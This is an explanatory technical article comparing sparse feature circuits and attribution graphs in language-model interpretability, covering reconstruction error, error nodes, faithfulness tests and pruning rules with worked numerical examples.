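# Error nodes, pruning thresholds and off-task features in sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs

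## How a model's behaviour is described with learned features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. For language models, one common approach is to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of learned features, each of which responds to something a person can often name, and then to draw a graph of the features that lead to an output. There are two main versions of this graph. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a whole task, usually averaged over many example sentences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a single prompt and calls it an attribution graph. Both graphs leave out part of the model's activity, because some of it does not fit the features and a cut-off removes most of what does. Some of the remaining features look irrelevant to the task.

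### A sentence and its verb

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A competent model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The teacher", and a lower one after "The teachers". Marks and colleagues use this pair of prompts to introduce their method. It is a good test case because the rule is simple and the right answer is always clear.

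*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum steps a circuit for subject-verb agreement must perform. It must detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and make the matching verb form more likely. The second step is trivial in "The teachers", where the subject is the last word, but not in "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject comes three words before the last word and the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular.

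For sentences of the second kind, Yao and colleagues found a small circuit in Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, one attention head carries the information forward, and eight neurons at the last word adjust the verb. Some of the eight push towards the wrong verb, so a correct account of a behaviour can include parts that work against it. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, and Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism.

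An explanation like this one includes a claim about meaning (these neurons respond to plural nouns) and a claim about cause (without them, the preference for the right verb shrinks). Researchers introduced learned features mainly to make claims about meaning easier. Claims about cause require experiments on the running model.

### Activations and neurons

The models in question are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The numbers that a component computes at one token position form a vector, its activation. Each position also has a residual stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the residual stream r after layer i as

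r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on one position at a time: it expands its input into a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate and projects the result back down. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into one score per vocabulary item, the logits, and from these it computes the probabilities of "is" and "are".

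Neurons, the single coordinates of these vectors, are the obvious units for a circuit, but many are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

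More recent results make the case for learned features over neurons weaker than it looked in 2023. Neurons had looked worse partly because of which coordinates researchers studied. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of an MLP's output. When Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden coordinates inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function, their circuits for verb agreement shrank by a factor of about 100. A better method of scoring the neurons made these circuits about as small as circuits of learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as learned features when one looks only at the inputs that activate them most. Over a neuron's wider range of activity, several unrelated themes appear. The remaining case for learned features therefore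 rests mostly on moderate activations and fine-grained concepts.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one component of a finished model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The SAE rewrites an activation x as

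x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, the dictionary feature. The non-negative number fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and b is a constant vector. The sum plus b is the reconstruction. The reconstruction error, ε(x), is defined as whatever the reconstruction leaves out, so the equation holds exactly.

An encoder computes the coefficients. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, using the encoder f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero. These dictionaries hold 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates, but on average only 3 to 215 are active per token, depending on the layer and component. Crowdworkers rated samples of features and neurons, and found the features significantly more interpretable. In the circuits for verb agreement, Marks and colleagues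 labelled some features as detectors of a noun's number and others as promoters of a particular verb form. These roles are close to the first and last steps that Yao and colleagues require.

SAE features describe a state, but they are less useful for describing how an MLP turns one state into another, because a feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) therefore proposed transcoders, which stand in for an MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input through a wider layer of sparsely active features. Transcoders can be large, with 163,840 features per layer in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

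Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but they write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If f(k) holds the activations of the features at layer k, the CLT predicts the MLP output at layer n as

ŷ(n) = Σ D(k→n) f(k), summed over all layers k up to n

where D(k→n) is a learned matrix that turns layer k's features into a contribution at layer n. A model often strengthens the same information over several layers, and a CLT can represent the whole chain with one feature, which makes for shorter paths in the graph. The cost, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, is that the CLT then has a different causal structure from the model it imitates. For both kinds of transcoder, the reconstruction error is the true MLP output minus the predicted one.

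### Why the features never add up to the activation

The error stays above zero for two reasons. The first is that a dictionary has a finite number of features. If the model uses a direction that no feature or combination of active features covers, that part of the activation ends up in ε(x). Ameisen and colleagues give this as one reason why their CLTs, with up to 30 million features, miss some of the model's computation.

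The second pressure comes from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. For the Pythia SAEs, the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations. If a single feature is present in the amount c, training minimises (c − f)² + λf, where f is the feature's activation. The solution is f = c − λ/2, so the activation is always too small, and if c is less than λ/2 the feature stays off.

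A small example shows both effects. Let x = (2.0, 1.1, 0.3), let the dictionary have features for the first two directions only, and let λ be 0.4. The best coefficients are 1.8 and 0.9, so the error is (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). The penalty causes the first two entries, and a missing feature causes the third. Other designs avoid the shrinkage but still leave something out. An SAE limited to k active features drops all but the k largest. If the penalty is instead λ for each active feature, whatever its strength, activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ.

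Earlier work found that the error falls towards a constant above zero as the dictionary grows. This limit is extrapolated from the sizes that researchers have trained, so it could be wrong for much larger dictionaries. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) builds on that finding and divides the error into features that a larger dictionary would learn, a further part that a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear part that stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows. The error is clearly not random noise, since a linear probe on the activation alone explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, and large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

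The SAEs for Pythia-70M explain between 83% and 99% of the variance of the activations, depending on the component, and leave the rest as error. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

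These percentages are averages over many kinds of text and all directions of the activation, so they do not measure how much the error matters for "is" and "are". A grammatical distinction may use very few of those directions. Yao and colleagues found that a single dimension of their attention head's 256-dimensional output carried essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. An error of a few per cent could contain all of a signal that size, or none of it, which is why both methods keep the error in the graph as separate nodes.

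### Testing what a circuit accounts for

To test whether a node matters, researchers change its value while the model runs and recompute everything downstream. Ablation is a change that removes the node's information. Zero ablation sets the value to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which removes what is specific to the sentence being tested but keeps what all the sentences share. Zero ablation is simpler, but it can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

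With a pair of sentences there is a more precise option. Let m be the metric log P("are") − log P("is"), let "The teacher" be the clean input and "The teachers" the patch input. The indirect effect of a node a is

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its value on the patch input) − m(clean input)

If m is −2.0 on "The teacher" and rises to −0.5 when one feature is set to its value on "The teachers", that feature's indirect effect is 1.5. A feature that responds to schools and is equally active on both sentences has an indirect effect of zero, however strongly it fires. When there is no second sentence to compare with, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead, which can give the same schools feature a large indirect effect. The choice of comparison therefore affects which features look relevant.

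Calculating the effect exactly requires a separate run of the model for every node, which is too slow for thousands of features, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients. The fastest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient of m with respect to the node by the change in the node's value, and it covers all nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass. It underestimates the effect for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so in their experiments they average the gradient over ten points between the two values, which takes more compute.

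For a whole circuit C, Marks and colleagues mean-ablate every node outside it and see how much of the model's performance remains:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit intact, m(M) the average for the full model, and m(∅) the average with every node ablated. For example, for sentences with a singular subject, m could be log P("is") − log P("are"). If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 (a slight general preference for "is") and the circuit 3.3, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Subtracting m(∅) keeps that general preference from counting towards the circuit's faithfulness.

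Marks and colleagues leave out the first third of the circuit when they test faithfulness, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences contain different words. The circuits that people study by eye may also score far below 0.8. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues chose a cut-off that gave a graph small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

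A circuit can score high even if the rest of the model can also produce the answer. To test for this, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and apply the same formula. The result is the complement score, which is ideally 0. If the rest of the model in the example scores 0.85, the complement score is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. The two scores need not add up to 1. If a model has two routes and either is enough alone, a circuit containing one of them can score close to 1 on both measures. If the model needs both routes, the same circuit can score close to 0 on both.

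Yao and colleagues use a related measure called necessity, which is the share of the preference for the right verb that disappears when the circuit is mean-ablated. Mean-ablating their circuit of 18 neurons and one head lowered the average preference from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. They avoid faithfulness because it is hard to say what counts as "everything else" when the circuit is a single component.

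Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for the complement score, where lower is better. Ameisen and colleagues use it for how much of the input to a graph's nodes comes from features rather than error nodes, where higher is better. A value of 0.8 would be bad on the first measure and fairly good on the second.

How much a feature graph explains about "is" and "are", or about any other behaviour, depends on three things. The first is whether the remainder carries part of the behaviour or could be deleted with little effect. The second is what the cut-off removes, and whether a slightly different cut-off would lead to a different explanation. The third is how the features that stay in the graph relate to the task.

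## How each method builds its error nodes

Error nodes make the parts of each graph add up to the model's real activity. In a sparse feature circuit, the error can change in response to earlier activity in the model, while in an attribution graph it is a constant. This difference determines how far back a researcher can trace a behaviour, and many of its consequences follow from the definitions alone.

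### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues first run the model normally. At every component that has an SAE, they compute the feature activations fᵢ(x) and the error ε(x), then replace the activation x with the sum Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x). This sum equals x, so the model's output does not change. But each fᵢ and the vector ε are now separate variables in the computation, so researchers can calculate how sensitive the metric m is to each of them.

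In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues build 19 error nodes per token position, one for the token embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every one of the six layers. The errors hold only 1% to 17% of the variance, but a small share does not guarantee a small effect. The SAE for the MLP output in layer 2 explains 99% of the variance, more than any other SAE, yet replacing that output with the SAE's reconstruction removes 12% of what the MLP contributes to next-token prediction, the largest loss for any of the 19 SAEs.

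Marks and colleagues treat ε as a constant when they differentiate with respect to the features of the same component. If they instead recomputed ε as x minus the reconstruction, the change in ε would cancel any change a feature made to the reconstruction. x would stay the same, and every feature would seem to have no effect. For nodes further upstream, they pass the gradient through as if the model contained no SAE at that point, so the effect attributed to an upstream node includes its effects through later errors as well as through later features.

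The estimated indirect effect of an error then has the same form as that of a feature. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to x on the clean input, and let Δ stand for the change from the clean input to the patch input. Attribution patching gives

IE(fᵢ) ≈ (g · vᵢ) Δfᵢ

IE(ε) ≈ g · Δε

The estimated effects of the features and the error add up to g · Δx, the estimated effect of the whole component.

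The earlier example had x = (2.0, 1.1, 0.3), features for the first two directions only, and an error of (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Suppose the patch input changes only the third coordinate, from 0.3 to −0.3, and g is (0.1, 0.4, −2.0). No feature changes, so every feature has an effect of zero. The error changes by (0, 0, −0.6), and its estimated effect is −2.0 × −0.6 = 1.2. The error's squared length is about 3% of the activation's, but the error accounts for all of the estimated effect on the metric.

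A gradient describes the metric only near the clean input. Suppose m is flat while a node's value is below 1 and rises one for one above it, and the value goes from 0 on the clean input to 3 on the patch input. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. Integrated gradients, the average over N points that Marks and colleagues use, comes closer:

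IE(a) ≈ [(1/N) Σ ∇m(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch)] · (a_patch − a_clean), with α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

With N = 10, seven of the ten points lie above 1, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. (Marks and colleagues print the formula without the factor 1/N, which is needed to put the estimate on the same scale as the exact effect.) For an error node, a is the whole vector. Marks and colleagues checked both estimates against exact effects on 30 sentences, for both features and errors, and integrated gradients was significantly more accurate. It takes more compute because it needs N gradients and separate passes for nodes that feed into one another.

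An error node can also have incoming edges. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d in directly connected components, the estimated effect of the edge is

IE(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

Read from right to left, the formula converts the change in u into a change in d, and that into a change in the metric. If d is an error, the middle factor is a matrix with one row for each of the activation's 512 coordinates, and computing it directly would take 512 backward passes. Marks and colleagues instead compute ∇_d m first, treat it as a constant, and differentiate the single number ∇_d m · d with respect to u, which takes two backward passes in total. For edges between the residual streams of successive layers, they subtract the routes that run through attention and the MLP to avoid counting them twice.

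With these edges, a researcher can trace a signal from a noun detector through an error node to a feature that promotes a verb form, even though the error node has no label.

### Why an error node is not comparable to a feature

A feature node is one number along a fixed direction, while an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers whose direction can differ on every input. A circuit of 90 features and 10 error nodes has 100 nodes, but it keeps 90 numbers from the features and 5,120 from the errors. If such a circuit matches the full model better than 100 neurons do, this may only be because it retains more of the model. Marks and colleagues therefore say that errors cannot be fairly compared to neurons, and they also score their circuits with error nodes removed. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, because the neurons of a component together make up its whole activation.

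Treating the error as one node can also make it look less important than it is, because the product g · Δε adds up contributions from many directions, and these can cancel. If one part of the error raises the metric by 0.60 and another lowers it by 0.55, the node's effect is 0.05. A cut-off of 0.1 would remove the whole node, but it would keep two separate features with effects of 0.60 and −0.55.

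In a circuit averaged over a dataset, a feature node refers to the same direction in every sentence, but an error node refers only to a place in the model, and the error there may differ from one sentence to the next.

### The replacement model

Attribution graphs describe a second model that Ameisen and colleagues build from the original. In its simplest form, the replacement model, the CLT's predictions replace all the MLP outputs, attention runs as usual, and there are no error terms. A mistake at one layer changes the input to the next, where the CLT has to work on activations unlike those it saw in training. This version predicted the same most likely token as the 18-layer model on about half of the test prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model.

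A substitute that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining why the original gave the answer it did. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the same construction for transcoders that each cover one layer. Its procedure has three steps:

- Run the original model on the prompt, and add to each transcoder's prediction the error it makes there.
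- Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, at their values on this prompt.
- Fix the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before each component uses it.

After these steps the only nonlinearity left is the activation function of each feature, which sets weak inputs to zero. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, so Ameisen and colleagues can calculate edges exactly. For a source feature s with activation a(s) and a target feature t, the edge is

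A(s → t) = a(s) w(s → t)

where w(s → t) is the total weight of all direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. For an error vector ε, the edge is

A(ε → t) = εᵀ J e(t)

where e(t) is the direction that feature t responds to and J is the matrix that sums the direct routes. The pre-activation of t, its value before the activation function, is the sum of its incoming edges plus any constant bias.

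Sparse feature circuits lack this exactness because their edges are linear approximations to a nonlinear model. Attribution graphs achieve it by holding everything nonlinear constant, including the errors. A constant does not depend on anything upstream, so an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Adding incoming edges would require describing how the original MLP's output depends on its input, which is the nonlinear computation that transcoders are meant to replace. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool for making these graphs, likewise computes the effects of error nodes on features and outputs, but no effects on error nodes.

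### Where tracing stops

Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In one of their examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what in the request triggered the refusal. The CLT probably predicts the MLP outputs badly on this prompt because it is unlike normal text.

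Ordinary graphs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a feature t has a pre-activation of 2.0, made up as follows:

| Source | Contribution to t |
|---|---|
| Upstream features | 1.1 |
| Token embeddings | 0.3 |
| Error nodes | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 |

A researcher can trace the 1.1 back through earlier features to the prompt, and the 0.3 comes directly from the prompt. The graph shows which layers and token positions the 0.6 comes from, but not its causes.

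Suppose one upstream feature supplies 0.5 of the 1.1, and no other feature feeding t depends on it. Halving this feature removes 0.25. The graph holds the 0.6 fixed, so it predicts a new pre-activation of 1.75.

In the original model, the MLPs between the two features receive a changed residual stream and compute new outputs. By assumption, the CLT's other features don't change, so any change in those outputs is a change in the error. If the new errors contribute 0.2 instead of 0.6, the pre-activation is 1.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 1.35. If t needs at least 1.5 to be active, it switches off in the original model, although the graph predicts that it stays on.

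In this example the upstream feature is responsible for a loss of 0.65, of which the graph shows 0.25. The error could also move the other way and make up for the weakened feature, and the graph would look the same. The method of Marks and colleagues would count the route through the error as part of the upstream feature's effect, because it lets gradients pass through later errors.

### Why an exact match is not evidence

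With the errors added back, every activation and output of the local replacement model equals that of the original on the chosen prompt, whatever the transcoder has learned. Even a transcoder that always outputs zero gives an exact match, because the error is then the MLP's entire output. The SAE equation likewise holds for any dictionary, including a random one. An exact match on one prompt is therefore guaranteed by construction and is no evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away.

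A transcoder that needs no correction is not necessarily more trustworthy, because low error only shows that its outputs match those of the layer it replaces. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that two mechanisms with the same outputs on every test count as equally faithful, even if the parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a model that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, so each output depends on only one number in the list. A transcoder trained on random lists learns this correctly. But when one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p, and its features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded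 to p. The original model does not treat p specially. The shortcut lowers the transcoder's training loss because it handles a frequent input with one active feature instead of three.

The shortcut can be exact on p. Suppose the new feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, or zero if that is negative. On p the activation is 1, the output is (1, 1, 1, 0, …), and the error is zero. If the first input drops to 0.5, the activation also drops to 0.5, and the feature outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …) instead of the correct (0.5, 1, 1, 0, …).

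Olah describes this note as informal and very preliminary, and a toy example cannot show how often real transcoders take such shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports another kind of shortcut, also in a small artificial model with a known mechanism. The cross-layer transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour.

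Ameisen and colleagues describe something similar in their 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step chain in which features for Copenhagen activate one another. The CLT's graph collapses this chain into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph leaves out. If the original model does this too, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism.

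Goodfire tested a CLT on a task for which earlier research had identified a mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. The earlier research had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year. The CLT contained features that respond to larger numbers, but the one that most influenced the answer 18 promoted high numbers with no clear dependence on the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Goodfire does not know why, but suggests that looking at one feature in isolation may hide what many features do together.

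### Perturbation tests

To compare mechanisms, researchers have to change something and see whether both models respond alike. For a single MLP, the Jacobian describes the response to small input changes by giving the amount each output coordinate changes per unit of change in each input coordinate. In Olah's example, the original's Jacobian on p has entries only on the diagonal, while the shortcut links each of the first three outputs to all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the shortcut disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly off.

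Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this agreement in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 22, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical up to scale. Features that closely match a single neuron accounted for nearly all of it, and the other features on their own reached about 0.05. The 0.3 is hard to judge by itself, because Olah expects even a good transcoder to fall short of a full match, since superposition blurs the original model's Jacobian. The gap between the two groups of features is more informative. It suggests that many features help to reconstruct the output without following how the MLP computes it. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

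Ameisen and colleagues compared how the 18-layer model and its local replacement responded to the same change, made at one token position at a time. They altered an upstream feature, added the direction that a feature responds to, or added a random direction. In the replacement, inactive features could switch on, but the errors kept their original values. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get the change's effect in each model, then compared the two effects.

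One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so at this stage the effects differ mainly in direction. The discrepancies compound over later layers, where the direction gradually gets worse while the size of the effect can become badly wrong.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations more accurately, but their responses to changes matched the model's slightly less well in direction and were further off in size. Reducing the error on ordinary text evidently does not make the transcoder respond to changes as the model does. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation causes much of the mistake in size, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement does not. The tests do not separate this effect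 from that of holding the errors constant. They also exclude disagreement caused by changes in attention patterns, because those patterns were held fixed in the original model too.

These results look worse than the experiments on individual graphs, in which suppressing a group of features usually had the effect the graph predicted, partly because those experiments were easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several features at once, looked for an effect in the right direction, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is also almost certain to agree with the graph, because the graph computes it from the same weights. Only the indirect effects, from the second step onwards, really test the graph's predictions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a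 rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. This measure includes direct effects, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict longer chains.

The features may also hold only part of each mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero was not enough. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. Error nodes would produce this pattern if they carried some of the same information as the features. In the example above, setting every upstream feature to zero still leaves t with 0.9, and 0.6 of that comes from the errors.

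## How the pruning rules decide what stays

Even a short prompt produces a graph too large to read. A cross-layer transcoder has on the order of a hundred active features per token position, and there can be millions of edges among them. Both methods therefore score the nodes and edges and discard the low-scoring ones. Marks and colleagues keep everything whose effect exceeds a fixed size, while Ameisen and colleagues rank by score and keep the highest-ranked ones until together they account for a fixed share of the total.

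### A fixed threshold on the indirect effect

To build a sparse feature circuit, Marks and colleagues estimate the indirect effect of every feature and error node for each example in the dataset. They average the estimates over the examples and keep a node if the absolute value of its average exceeds the node threshold, T_N. They select edges the same way, using an edge threshold, T_E. The accompanying code, *feature circuits*, takes the two thresholds as separate settings.

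Both thresholds are in the units of the metric. For verb agreement, the metric is a difference of log probabilities. The 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause used a T_N of 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, a node had to change the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities by roughly 10% on a typical sentence to stay in the circuit.

How effects are averaged depends on the data. If all the sentences follow one template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two token positions as two nodes. Otherwise they add up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging, so it appears in the circuit only once. With a threshold of 0.1, a feature with an effect of 0.06 at each of two positions is pruned under the first procedure but kept under the second, where its effect is 0.12.

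Effects keep their signs when they are averaged over examples. If a feature raises the metric by 0.3 on half of the sentences and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, its average effect is zero and it is pruned, even though it affects the metric on every sentence.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the combined effect of the nodes it removes. A threshold of 0.1 removes fifty features with effects of 0.05 each, which total 2.5, but keeps a single feature with an effect of 0.2. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones that share its effect, all of them can fall below the threshold even though the model hasn't changed. The separate edge threshold, T_E, can also leave a node with no outgoing edges. If T_E is 0.05, a node whose effect of 0.12 is split across four outgoing edges of 0.03 each would stay in the graph but lose all four edges.

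### Influence in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output. They start with the matrix of edge weights, in which each row holds the inputs to one node, and take absolute values. They then divide each row by its sum, so the inputs to every node add up to 1. With A as the resulting matrix, the influence along all paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

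where I is the identity matrix. A itself holds the direct connections, A² the two-step paths, and so on, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. The graph has no cycles, so the powers of A eventually become zero and the sum is finite.

A node's influence on the output is its entry in the logit's row of B. If the graph includes several logits, the score is an average of their rows, weighted by the probability of each token. A feature with an influence of 0.5 on "is" (probability 0.7) and 0.1 on "are" (probability 0.2) scores 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. (The published pseudocode multiplies B by these weights from the wrong side. Taken literally, it would give every node a score of zero.)

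Consider a graph with one logit L, two features F1 and F2, two error nodes E1 and E2, and one token T. After normalisation, the inputs are:

- L receives 0.6 from F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from E1.
- F1 receives 0.6 from T and 0.4 from E2.
- F2 receives 1.0 from T.

T has no direct edge to L but reaches it through both features, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.66. E2 reaches L only through F1, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The ranking is:

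| Node | Influence | Running total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.66 | 0.66 | 35% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 66% |
| F2 | 0.30 | 1.56 | 82% |
| E2 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 95% |
| E1 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 100% |

The total exceeds 1 because a path adds to the score of every node on it. This can be pictured as a random walk that starts at L and moves backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, until it reaches a token or an error node. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it, and the total of 1.90 is the average number of steps. Keeping 80% of the cumulative influence therefore doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output.

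To check that influence is a sensible basis for ranking, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports ranking by influence rather than by the simpler measures, but it doesn't establish where to set the pruning threshold.

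### The node that crosses the line

The default node threshold is 0.8. In the example, adding F2 raises the running total from 66% to 82%, so a rule that keeps nodes only while the total is at most 80% removes F2, but a rule that keeps the smallest set reaching 80% retains it.

The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues uses the first reading for nodes and the second for edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which shares an author with that work, describes the second reading for both. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also describes selecting features by the second reading. The *circuit-tracer* documentation describes the setting as keeping nodes with cumulative influence of at least the threshold. This presumably refers to the cumulative influence of the kept set as a whole, because applying the rule to each node would keep the lowest-ranked nodes.

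In a graph of several hundred nodes, one node more or less rarely matters. But the first reading fails badly when influence is concentrated. If the top node alone holds 85% of the total influence, it already exceeds the limit, so the rule keeps no nodes.

### Pruning the edges

Ameisen and colleagues prune edges after pruning nodes. They first normalise the inputs again, so the removed nodes' shares pass to the remaining ones. They then score each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it leads to, or by the token's probability if that node is a logit. They keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total score.

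If T, F1 and F2 survive the first step, L's inputs become 0.67 from F1 and 0.33 from F2, and each feature now receives all its input from T. The four edges score 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. Each of the two weakest edges has a sixth of the total score, so all four stay. In real graphs, which contain a great many very weak edges, the two steps together typically cut the number of edges by a factor of about 500 and the number of nodes by a factor of about 10.

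The second normalisation also makes F1 appear to depend on T alone in the pruned graph, although 40% of its input originally came from an error node.

### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the graph completeness score as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence. It defines the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end influence that runs from the tokens to the output entirely through features.

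In the unpruned example, the fraction of input that does not come from errors is 0.9 for L, 0.6 for F1 and 1.0 for F2. With a weight of 1 for L, this gives

completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 1.56 / 1.9 ≈ 0.82

The replacement score is T's influence, 0.66, which is the probability that the backward walk ends at T rather than at an error node.

When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count pruned nodes as errors. If F2 is pruned, only 0.6 of L's input is accounted for, and the one remaining path from T contributes 0.6 × 0.6. Replacement falls from 0.66 to 0.36, and completeness falls to (0.6 + 0.36) / 1.6 = 0.60. Removing E1 and E2 changes neither score, because they already counted as errors. Without this convention, pruning would improve the scores, because the only path left would be T to F1 to L, and a replacement score computed on that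 graph alone would be 1.

A partly explained feature still adds to the completeness score, while every error along a path lowers the replacement score. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Path length could account for most of the gap in replacement scores. If every node received the same share c of its input from features and tokens, a path of n steps would keep about cⁿ of its influence. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. These figures give 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported scores. This rough calculation suggests that a low replacement score can reflect long paths as much as large errors.

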